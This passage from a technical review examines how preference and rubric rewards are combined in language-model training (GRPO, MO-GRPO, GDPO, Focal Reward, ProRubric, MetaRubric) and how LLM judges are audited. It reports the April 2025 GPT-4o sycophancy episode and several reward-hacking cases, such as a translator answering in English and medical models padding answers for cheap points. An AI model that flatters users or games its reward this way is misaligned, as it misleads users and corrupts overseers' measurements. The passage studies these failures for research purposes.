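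The other imprints also depend on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models label 1 percent of the data, the smaller models largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on harmlessness and somewhat less on helpfulness, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were uncorrelated. The published list of features doesn't include length, so the preference for length that Fein and colleagues found in this model may be part of the imprints of helpfulness and eloquence.

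### Disagreement with the human labels

Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's agreement with the human choices from 57 to 74 percent of pairs. But in 8 percent of pairs, the model agreed with the raters before training and scored the rejected response higher afterward.

| Effect of training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Started to agree | 26% | 74% |
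| Continued to agree | 48% | 86% |
| Continued to disagree | 18% | 34% |
| Stopped agreeing | 8% | 47% |

The 17-point gain in overall agreement is the share of pairs that training fixed minus the share it broke. Overall agreement would still have improved if most of the broken pairs had involved one criterion.

Some of the disagreements may be the raters' mistakes. In 73 percent of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither response. Revel and colleagues read some pairs themselves and often couldn't tell which response was better. In one example, a user asks about shooting holes in a Chinese flag. One reply says "Sure" and then suggests finding another way to express yourself, while the other tells the user to stop asking questions about the United States government. Neither is a good answer, but a rater has to choose one.

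The last column of the table is also evidence against the raters, but it is weaker than it looks. Where the reward model continued to disagree with the raters, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with them too. Revel and colleagues derived GPT-4 Turbo's preference from its labels, giving priority to helpfulness when the two target features conflicted. A rater who chose a safe refusal over a helpful but harmful answer would therefore count as disagreeing with GPT-4 Turbo. The two models could also share a bias, such as one toward polished text.

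Style can also change the reward model's preferences. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1 percent of the dataset without changing the meaning, and agreement with the human choices fell by 3 points. Reversals were more likely when the preferred response became less positive in tone or the rejected one more positive.

A reward model that disagrees with a careless label may be right. Systematic mistakes are worse, such as when raters miss false claims in confident answers or, if the rater-state hypothesis is correct, choose differently when distressed. A reward model will learn these patterns, and learning them will raise its measured agreement with the labels.

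### Style and honesty as sparse features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied which features inside a language model preference training relies on. They used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, leaving the models unchanged and training only a small adapter that could strengthen or weaken the features a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. The training method, SimPO, uses a modified Bradley–Terry formula and, like DPO, trains directly on choices. The choices came from a version of the public UltraFeedback dataset that a reward model had annotated.

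Another language model sorted the features into categories using short descriptions of them. "Style" covered features such as punctuation, lists and headings, and "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, ethics and safety. After training, the share of active features that were alignment features fell by 44 percent in the 2B model and 54 percent in the 9B model. The share of style features rose by 155 and 256 percent, respectively.

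Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the training loss, which is higher when the model fits the choices worse.

| Adapter's changes | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All kept | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

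Without the adapter, the losses were 6.99 for the 2B model and 6.09 for the 9B model. Switching off style therefore undid about 58 percent of the adapter's improvement in the 2B model and about 21 percent in the 9B model. Switching off alignment undid about 1 percent in the 2B model and 6 percent in the 9B model. Per feature, switching off style raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off alignment in the 2B model, and about 5.5 times as much in the 9B model.

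When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter for the 9B model without the style features, it fit the choices nearly as well as the original, with a loss of 2.62 compared with 2.46. As in the example of honesty and length, the data allowed more than one explanation, and training had relied on style more than necessary. The 2B model had more trouble without style, with a loss of 3.90. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, nevertheless rose from 56.1 to 60.1. The 9B model's score rose by only 0.7 points, which could be chance.

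The category labels are not very reliable. A researcher checked 300 features per category for each model and confirmed only 53 to 55 percent of those labelled as alignment, compared with 82 to 93 percent of those labelled as style. The automatic labels also missed about two thirds of the style features in the 9B sample. Ferrao and colleagues recalculated the ratios, assuming that wrongly included features had no effect. Style features still had about 22 times as much effect per feature as alignment features in the 2B model, and about 3 times as much in the 9B model.

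Even with perfect labels, activity in the alignment category would be a poor measure of honesty. The category covers honesty, planning and refusals, but also deception, flattery and violence, so a fall in its activity could mean that the model is suppressing bad behaviour. Ferrao and colleagues did not report results for honesty alone.

The adapter also badly damaged the models. The 9B model's win rate on a general test of response quality fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and many answers had no spaces between words. Ordinary preference training doesn't usually cause this kind of damage, so it may not depend on style to the same extent. The experiment shows that the choices in this dataset can reward style heavily, but it doesn't show how much honesty a typical model learns from them.

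### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

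One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of users. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

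Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.5 points above a flattering one. If a new signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 points above the candid one, the flattering reply wins by 0.3 points overall. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but their feedback didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results from users and released the update, which it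 later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term user satisfaction more weight.

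OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems of honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even small updates. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the failure, and they don't show whether the new process works.

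The episode fits much of the definition of a neglected criterion. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the combined reward evidently didn't discourage it enough. The model's behaviour got worse while the overall results looked good. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the criterion was lost mainly when the company weighted and combined its reward signals.

But the Model Spec is not a scoring rubric, and OpenAI published no weight for avoiding sycophancy to compare with its actual influence. OpenAI also didn't say what the primary signal measured. It may have penalized sycophancy directly, or rewarded something like accuracy that correlated with candour. In the second case, sycophancy was never a separate criterion in the reward, and the protection against it was a side effect that a new signal could outweigh. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published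 no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs-up signal remains uncertain.

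## Why does training on a combined score improve some criteria and not others?

Even if a grader scores every criterion correctly, training on the sum of those scores can make a model better on some criteria and worse on others. The model learns from differences between its own attempts at the same request, so a criterion has little influence when those attempts score nearly the same on it, whatever its stated weight.

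### How GRPO uses the scores

GRPO, which Gunjal and colleagues used to train models on rubric scores, repeats a short cycle. In the version that *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) describes, the model first writes eight responses to one prompt. A reward function then gives each response a number, which for a rubric is usually the sum of its criterion scores. Next, the algorithm calculates each response's advantage, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

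Aⱼ = (Sⱼ − S̄) / σ

Here Sⱼ is the total reward of response j, and S̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's total rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for moving far from the starting model keep the changes small.

An older method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict rewards. It must hold four models in memory at once, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). GRPO doesn't need the extra model because it compares each response's reward with the group's average instead.

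Suppose a rubric scores helpfulness and honesty from 0 to 2 each, and four responses earn totals of 2, 3, 3 and 4. Subtracting the average of 3 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.82 gives advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. One of the responses that scored 3 may be fully helpful but only partly honest, and the other fully honest but only partly helpful. Training ignores both because their advantages are 0.

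Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response also gets the same advantage. If a response contains one false sentence but still scores well because it is helpful, training makes that sentence more likely too.

### Which criterion the advantage follows

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely the advantage follows each criterion. Let Rᵢ be the reward for criterion i, with standard deviation σᵢ, and let S be the sum of all the rewards. The advantage is S minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. Neither step changes a correlation, so

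Corr(Rᵢ, A) = Corr(Rᵢ, S) = Cov(Rᵢ, S) / (σᵢσ)

The covariance of Rᵢ with the sum is its covariance with itself, which is σᵢ², plus its covariances with all the other rewards. If Xᵢ stands for the total of those other covariances, then

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σᵢσ)

When the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ / σ. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the standard deviation of their sum is √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10. Their correlations with the advantage are then 1 / 5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5 / 5.10 ≈ 0.98. The squares of these correlations, 0.04 and 0.96, are the two criteria's variance shares.

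A response that is one standard deviation above average on the first criterion and one standard deviation below average on the second has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78. Training therefore makes such a response less likely, even though the rubric gives both criteria the same weight.

The derivation assumes an infinitely large group. In a real group, the same formula holds with the standard deviations and covariances of that group's own responses. A criterion can therefore vary a great deal across a dataset and still have no influence. For example, a model might always answer safely on half of its prompts and never on the other half. A developer who pooled all the responses would see that safety varies a lot, but the responses within each group would be all safe or all unsafe, so GRPO would get no signal about safety.

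### Translations that stopped being translations

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy with BLEURT, an automatic score, and the other measured readability. Training Llama, a 3-billion-parameter model, with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's translations better than the original model's only 35.6 percent of the time.

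In one example, the trained model answered in English instead of Japanese, writing "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This scored 0.99 on the readability formula, presumably because it contains no difficult Japanese words, and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation of the same passage, from a model trained with the researchers' improved method, scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT. A plain sum therefore rewards the model for not translating, since the English sentence totals 1.56 and the Japanese one 1.09.

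The improved method, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them:

A = (R₁ − R̄₁) / σ₁ + (R₂ − R̄₂) / σ₂ + …

Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation puts them on the same scale. With two uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1 / √2, or about 0.71, with the advantage, instead of 0.20 and 0.98. Llama's readability rose only to 0.69, but its accuracy also rose slightly, to 0.66, and GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's 68.8 percent of the time.

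The failure occurred partly because the readability measure didn't detect when a text was in the wrong language. In a similar experiment on translation into Chinese, the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7 to 68.7 percent with GRPO and fell to 5.6 percent with MO-GRPO. Correcting the reward with a large penalty for the wrong language removed most of the difference between the methods. The shares dropped to 1.2 percent with GRPO and 0.6 percent with MO-GRPO, and GPT-4o-mini chose their translations over the original model's at similar rates (71.5 and 74.0 percent).

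The two rewards also did not measure something that affected GPT-4o-mini's judgments. It preferred Qwen's Japanese translations after MO-GRPO training in 88.8 percent of comparisons, although their accuracy score stayed at 0.67 and their readability score rose by only 0.01.

### Normalizing before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same remedy for a different reason. It argues that adding the rewards first loses information. Suppose two responses can each earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both, although the winner in the second group is better on two criteria and the winner in the first on only one.

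GDPO normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results, which gives −0.71 and 0.71 for the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 for the second. It also rescales these sums across the whole training batch so that advantages don't keep growing as developers add criteria.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model being trained to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, checked their format. The figures are averages over five runs.

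| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For a model twice the size, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The third row is a check on the correlation formula. Dividing a group's totals by one number doesn't change any correlation within that group, so by the formula both versions of GRPO should have treated format alike. But the division also affects how much each group counts. If all the responses in a group make equally correct calls and differ only in format, their totals are close together, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the differences. Without the division, groups that differ in correctness can produce much larger advantages and outweigh the others. This probably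 explains the total loss of format, though the experiment didn't test this effect separately.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel a criterion's weight. Suppose the responses in a group differ on only one criterion, with reward R and weight w. The total score then varies as w × R, and its standard deviation is w times that of R. The division cancels w, so GRPO's advantages are the same whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. A trivial criterion therefore gets full influence whenever the responses tie on all the important ones. GDPO avoids this by normalizing each reward before applying the weights.

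Even GDPO doesn't ensure that the model improves on the right criterion first. In a second experiment, models solved competition mathematics problems and earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Keeping answers short is much easier than solving the problems. With both GDPO and GRPO, the smallest model earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered better with GDPO than with GRPO.

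Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult math competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Gating the length reward, so that the model earned it only when its answer was correct, changed the model's priorities more effectively.

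### What equal influence gets wrong

Giving every criterion equal influence can override a designer's priorities. Suppose a designer multiplies the honesty score by 3 and the style score by 1, and the original scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. With GRPO, honesty has a correlation of 0.95 with the advantage, and style has a correlation of 0.32. If the algorithm instead normalizes each weighted reward separately, normalization cancels the weights and both correlations become 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some rewards are less reliable. They suggest multiplying each reward's advantage by a weight but leave the choice of weights to future work.

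Equal influence can also leave a model with little to learn when criteria conflict. If two normalized rewards have correlation ρ, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ) / 2) with the combined advantage. At ρ = −0.8 that is only 0.32, because the rewards mostly cancel. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO hardly changed either score, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this the right outcome when both rewards are important, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained almost nothing.

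A third difficulty is noise in the judge's scores. Suppose all eight responses in a group are safe, but the judge wrongly fails one of them. Before normalization, this is a one-point error on one rubric item. After separate normalization, the response has an advantage of about −2.5 on safety. If half the group had failed, each failing response would get only about −0.9. Rarer failures therefore receive larger penalties, which helps when the failure is real but does harm when the judge is wrong.

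Normalization can also reduce noise. In another of Ichihara and colleagues' tests, an agent chose among 50 options, and three rewards measured the quality of each choice with random errors of very different sizes. The noisiest reward dominated the sum, and GRPO learned the more precise rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO found good options sooner because it divides each reward by its standard deviation, which shrank the noisy one. Dividing this way gives more weight to rewards that vary little, which suppresses noise when those rewards are precise but amplifies it when the responses don't differ and only the judge's errors remain.

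Developers can avoid the second case by estimating each reward's standard deviation in advance and keeping it fixed. When Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation, it also prevented the readability problem, but scores were slightly lower than with MO-GRPO. Developers can also drop unreliable criteria. *RAR^2* (2026) keeps only those that a judge scores consistently and that separate the responses in a group, and reports average improvements of 3.1 and 3.7 percent over ordinary rubric training for two Qwen models. But judges are probably less consistent about honesty or good judgment than about word counts, so a filter for consistency could remove the criteria that most need attention.

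### Saturation

A criterion is saturated when nearly all responses get full marks on it, which leaves almost no differences in score to learn from. This is harmless if the model has mastered the criterion. If the model later gets worse at it, the scores will differ again and the training signal will return.

Saturation does harm when responses get full marks they don't deserve. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a run that rewarded a model only for giving the right decision word. Almost from the start, every response did so, so the reward reached its maximum and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal. The true quality of the responses, which the researchers could measure exactly, ended at 0.71, compared with a maximum reward of 1. *AVCORP* (2026) describes using five equally weighted rewards to train a model to identify hidden "Evil" players in a game. Four of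 the rewards saturated. The model could max out two of those four without identifying the Evil players, so the researchers replaced those two.

The same problem affects criteria that the model rarely satisfies. If it satisfies a criterion in 1 percent of its responses, all eight responses in a group will fail that criterion 92.3 percent of the time (0.99⁸), and the criterion then has no influence. A criterion that the model satisfies half the time produces a signal in more than 99 percent of groups. GRPO therefore learns most readily from criteria of moderate difficulty, which may not be the ones the rubric's designers care about most.

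Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adjust the weights to follow the model's progress. For each group, they estimate how saturated a criterion is by averaging the responses' scores on it, counting the responses with higher total rewards more heavily. If P is that average as a fraction of full marks, the criterion's new weight is

new weight ∝ old weight × (1 − P)²

A tiny constant added inside the brackets keeps the weight above zero, and the method rescales all the weights to keep their total the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.5, the factors are 0.01 and 0.25, so the less saturated criterion counts 25 times as much as the other.

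Huang and colleagues trained three models on two sets of 10,000 examples and tested them on six benchmarks of writing, conversation, science and medicine. They compared Focal Reward with several fixed ways of combining scores, including equal weights and weights chosen by GPT-4o. The table shows average scores across the benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Best fixed method | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
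| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The gains over the best fixed method are 1.38 to 2.50 points, so most of the improvement over the untrained model came from rubric training itself. These benchmarks measure general quality and can't show whether a neglected criterion recovered. In a separate analysis that comes closer to testing this, Focal Reward achieved higher scores and pass rates than fixed weights on criteria where the untrained model had scored below 5 out of 10.

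### Compensation during training

Compensation does more damage in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the model can learn which points are cheap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the incentive with a simple formula. If the model satisfies criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward under a weighted sum, ignoring penalties, is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

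Raising the probability of meeting a criterion by 10 points adds the same reward per unit of weight, however hard that increase is to achieve. A reminder to drink water can add as much reward as correctly recognizing an emergency, and the model can already write the reminder.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt. An LLM judge then scored the model's responses for coverage, using the kind of rubric used in training, and for appropriateness, using physician-written criteria held out of training.

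| Version of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum made answers four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness, because the appropriateness score stayed about the same when the researchers cut the answers by 42 percent. Replacing the judge with one from another model family also didn't change the ranking of the methods.

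The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or choosing tests. A group earns its points only if the response satisfies all the criteria in it. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model satisfies two of them 90 percent of the time and the third 10 percent of the time. If these are independent, the model satisfies all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1 percent of the time. Raising the third probability by 10 points adds 8.1 points to that rate, while raising an easy one by 10 points adds only 0.9. The same improvement therefore adds nine times as much to the expected score when it is on the difficult criterion, whereas in a sum with equal weights it would add the same amount on any criterion.

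Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's points for a failure such as delaying urgent care. The benefit also appeared in a larger model, where appropriateness was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the summed score.

ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the rubric's requirements. A high score in one group can also still partly offset a low score in another, because the method adds up the group scores.

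The tests with edited answers show another limit. Under the weighted sum, naming a medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Grouping the original criteria removed this bonus (−0.3 points), but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise. With ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points, but naming an item without analysing it still raised the reward by 2.2. Strict groups may also slow learning. If the model satisfied the third criterion in the example only 1 percent of the time, just 6 percent of sets of eight responses would contain one that earned the points.

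Whether quality falls also depends on the domain. When two LLM judges compared answers without seeing a rubric, both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine and the trained model's in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed about science.

### Credit for something that isn't there

No way of combining scores can fix a criterion that the judge passes by mistake. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a stent patient who wants to know how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

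Fan and Yoon tested how often this happens with 1,000 responses from training. GPT-5.5 deleted whatever a response needed to satisfy a particular criterion and left general statements in place. Among responses that had received credit for the criterion before the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0 percent and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8 percent. Their pass rates on these responses fell by only 18 and 30 percentage points, so the criteria had about 18 and 30 percent of their stated weight. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, and the judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 percent of their awards.

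When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with these judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. A single wrongly awarded point can make GRPO reinforce a response it should discourage, because the point may lift the response's score from below its group's average to above it.

MetaRubric has the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. It then uses the lowest of the three scores. The method also rewards responses from which a small model can answer factual questions, trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact, and periodically rewrites unclear criteria. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, it raised accuracy by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points over ordinary GRPO training, depending on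 the model. Because the method combines several changes, the overall gain doesn't show how much each one contributed.

*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) examines models that answer questions from retrieved documents. On PubMedQA, the models averaged 0.21 accuracy after training, compared with 0.51 before, counting only answers they stated themselves. A judge without access to the correct answers would still have rated the trained models' outputs as highly faithful to the documents.

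### Does the extra weight go to what matters?

A criterion's weight in training represents how important it is and also affects how much training focuses on improving it. Moving weight away from criteria the model has mastered makes sense for focusing training, since there is little left to gain on them, but it can make the weights misrepresent how important each criterion is.

Suppose a rubric gives a safe dose a weight of 5 and a local phone number a weight of 1, and the model gets 95 percent of full marks on the dose and 40 percent on the phone number. Focal Reward's formula turns the weights into 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125 and 1 × 0.6² = 0.36 before rescaling, so the phone number now counts nearly 29 times as much as the dose. If doses become less accurate in general, their weight rises again, because the method recalculates it for every group. Rare violations are more worrying, because if seven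 of eight responses get full marks for safety and one gets none, P is at least about 0.875, and the safety weight shrinks to less than 2 percent of its original value before rescaling. Separate normalization instead gives the one unsafe response an unusually strong penalty.

MetaRubric limits how far weights can move. It sorts criteria into four levels: nice-to-have, should-have, must-have and contraindication, meaning something the response must avoid. It then groups similar criteria within each level and updates each group's adjustment τ:

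new τ = old τ + η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

Each criterion's weight is the base weight for its level multiplied by e^τ, and η controls how fast the weight changes. Limits on τ keep the levels in order, so a nice-to-have that the model often misses can't outweigh a comparable must-have. This protects the designers' priorities only if they assigned the criteria to the right levels.

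Both methods also depend on detecting failures. If a judge gives credit for missing content, the criterion looks mastered and Focal Reward lowers its weight, which deepens the neglect. A criterion that is impossible to satisfy, or that the judge wrongly marks as failed every time, will look like the model's greatest weakness. Fan and Yoon measure failures in a separate grading pass that doesn't affect the training reward, which helps if that pass catches errors the first one missed.

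Reweighting also can't help when every response in a group fails a criterion. To help the model succeed, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, rank criteria by weight times the number of responses in the group that fail them, add the top few to the prompt as a hint, and have the model try again. They keep new responses that score above the original group's average on the whole rubric, and train the model to write such responses without the hint. Compared with standard rubric training, this raised average scores by 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter one.

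Hou and colleagues' ranking still mixes importance with difficulty. A criterion with a weight of 5 that one response in eight fails ranks equal to a criterion with a weight of 1 that five in eight fail. But the ranking only determines which criteria the model gets help with, and the reward keeps the rubric's original weights.

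## How can the weight of each criterion be measured?

Developers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of trusted raters, but the level of agreement hardly changes when the grader neglects one criterion. Four other methods come closer to measuring each criterion's weight: fitting a formula to many verdicts, testing how well the criterion scores explain the verdicts, planting violations, and selecting real responses on which the criteria conflict.

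### Why agreement misses neglect

If harmlessness decides 2 percent of comparisons, a judge that guesses at random on those loses only 1 percentage point of agreement with raters. If its agreement would otherwise be 80 percent, a test on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the loss.

Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are valid, and it recommends measures that correct for chance. One such measure is Cohen's kappa:

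κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 1 percent of responses are unsafe and a judge passes everything, it agrees with a correct safety label 99 percent of the time. But chance agreement is also 99 percent, so κ is 0 and the failure is obvious. κ reveals the failure this clearly only if the judge and the raters label safety itself. If they instead make an overall choice between two responses, chance agreement is about 50 percent. Guessing on harmlessness then lowers the judge's agreement from 80 to 79 percent and κ from 0.60 to 0.58.

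A judge can also achieve some of its agreement without applying the criteria. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict the labels in public test sets from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. When choosing between two responses, the programs matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer 59.7 percent of the time in RewardBench, a test for reward models whose designers had tried to control for length.

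Sample size is also a problem. If 1 percent of responses violate a criterion, a random sample of 300 contains about three violations on average and has a 5 percent chance of containing none (0.99³⁰⁰). A judge that misses half of all violations has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends checking a judge on only 30 to 50 labelled examples. Its companion page, *Build an expert judge*, calls thirty expert labels "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. Experts may well label more accurately, but at a 1 percent violation rate, thirty randomly chosen responses have a 74 percent chance of containing no violations.

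Google also recommends running a judge several times on the same text and comparing it with at least one other model. If both models ignore honesty in every run, their scores can still agree, so neither check reveals the neglect. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) suggests giving less weight to judges in a panel whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops several near-copies from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't help if every judge on the panel neglects the same criterion.

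### Regression on criterion scores

An auditor can estimate weights by fitting a formula that predicts overall verdicts from criterion scores, as Hosking and colleagues did for human raters and Cao and colleagues for LLM judges. The method needs no special responses, so it also works on existing data. The standard error of bᵢ, the fitted weight of criterion i, shows when those data are too thin:

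SE(bᵢ) ≈ σ / (sᵢ × √n × √(1 − Rᵢ²))

Here n is the number of verdicts, σ is the standard deviation of the formula's prediction errors, sᵢ is the standard deviation of criterion i, and Rᵢ² is the share of that criterion's variance that the other criteria can predict.

When violations are rare, sᵢ is small. With 300 responses, a 1 percent violation rate and an error of 1 point on a five-point scale, the standard error is 0.58 points. The margin of error is about 1.1 points either way, so the auditor could hardly tell a full-point penalty from no penalty.

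Correlated criteria make Rᵢ² large. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.93, the standard error is 2.7 times what it would be without the correlation, and the auditor needs about seven times as many verdicts to get the same precision.

If the same rater supplies the verdicts and the criterion scores, the halo effect can inflate the fitted weight of a neglected criterion. Having different people score the criteria prevents this, but random error in their scores lowers the fitted weight. If half the variance in their honesty scores is random error and the criteria are uncorrelated, the fitted weight for honesty will be about half its true value, which an auditor could mistake for neglect.

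Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, used regression in a broader audit of rubrics from six sources. An LLM judge scored both responses in 1,000 pairs from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the human choice from the differences. They summarized how evenly the weights were spread with an entropy measure:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k, where pᵢ = |bᵢ| / (|b₁| + … + |bₖ|)

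H is 1 if all k weights are equal and 0 if only one criterion counts. The six sources averaged between 0.87 and 0.93, but a high value doesn't rule out neglect. If 19 of 20 criteria have equal weights and the last has a weight of zero, H is log 19 / log 20, or 0.98. H also doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so a criterion that people vote against counts as much as one they reward.

PReMISE can also repair a rubric by dropping criteria on which the chosen responses seldom beat the rejected ones. This raised judges' average agreement with human choices from 65.0 to 68.6 percent. However, a criterion that raters neglect produces the same pattern as an irrelevant one, so the repair could delete the criterion that needs protection. Roy and colleagues say their framework is not meant for safety floors and other goals that should override preferences.

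### Schematic adherence

Regression also shows how much of the verdict the criteria explain in total. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. They returned to Arena-Hard-Auto with the five criteria from *Style Outweighs Substance*, and each judgment produced five criterion scores and an overall score, all from 1 to 5. Adherence is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

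Here oᵢ is the overall score in judgment i, ôᵢ is the score that the fitted formula predicts from the five criterion scores, and ō is the average overall score. The researchers tried a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fit better.

| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained by the flexible formula | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
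| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
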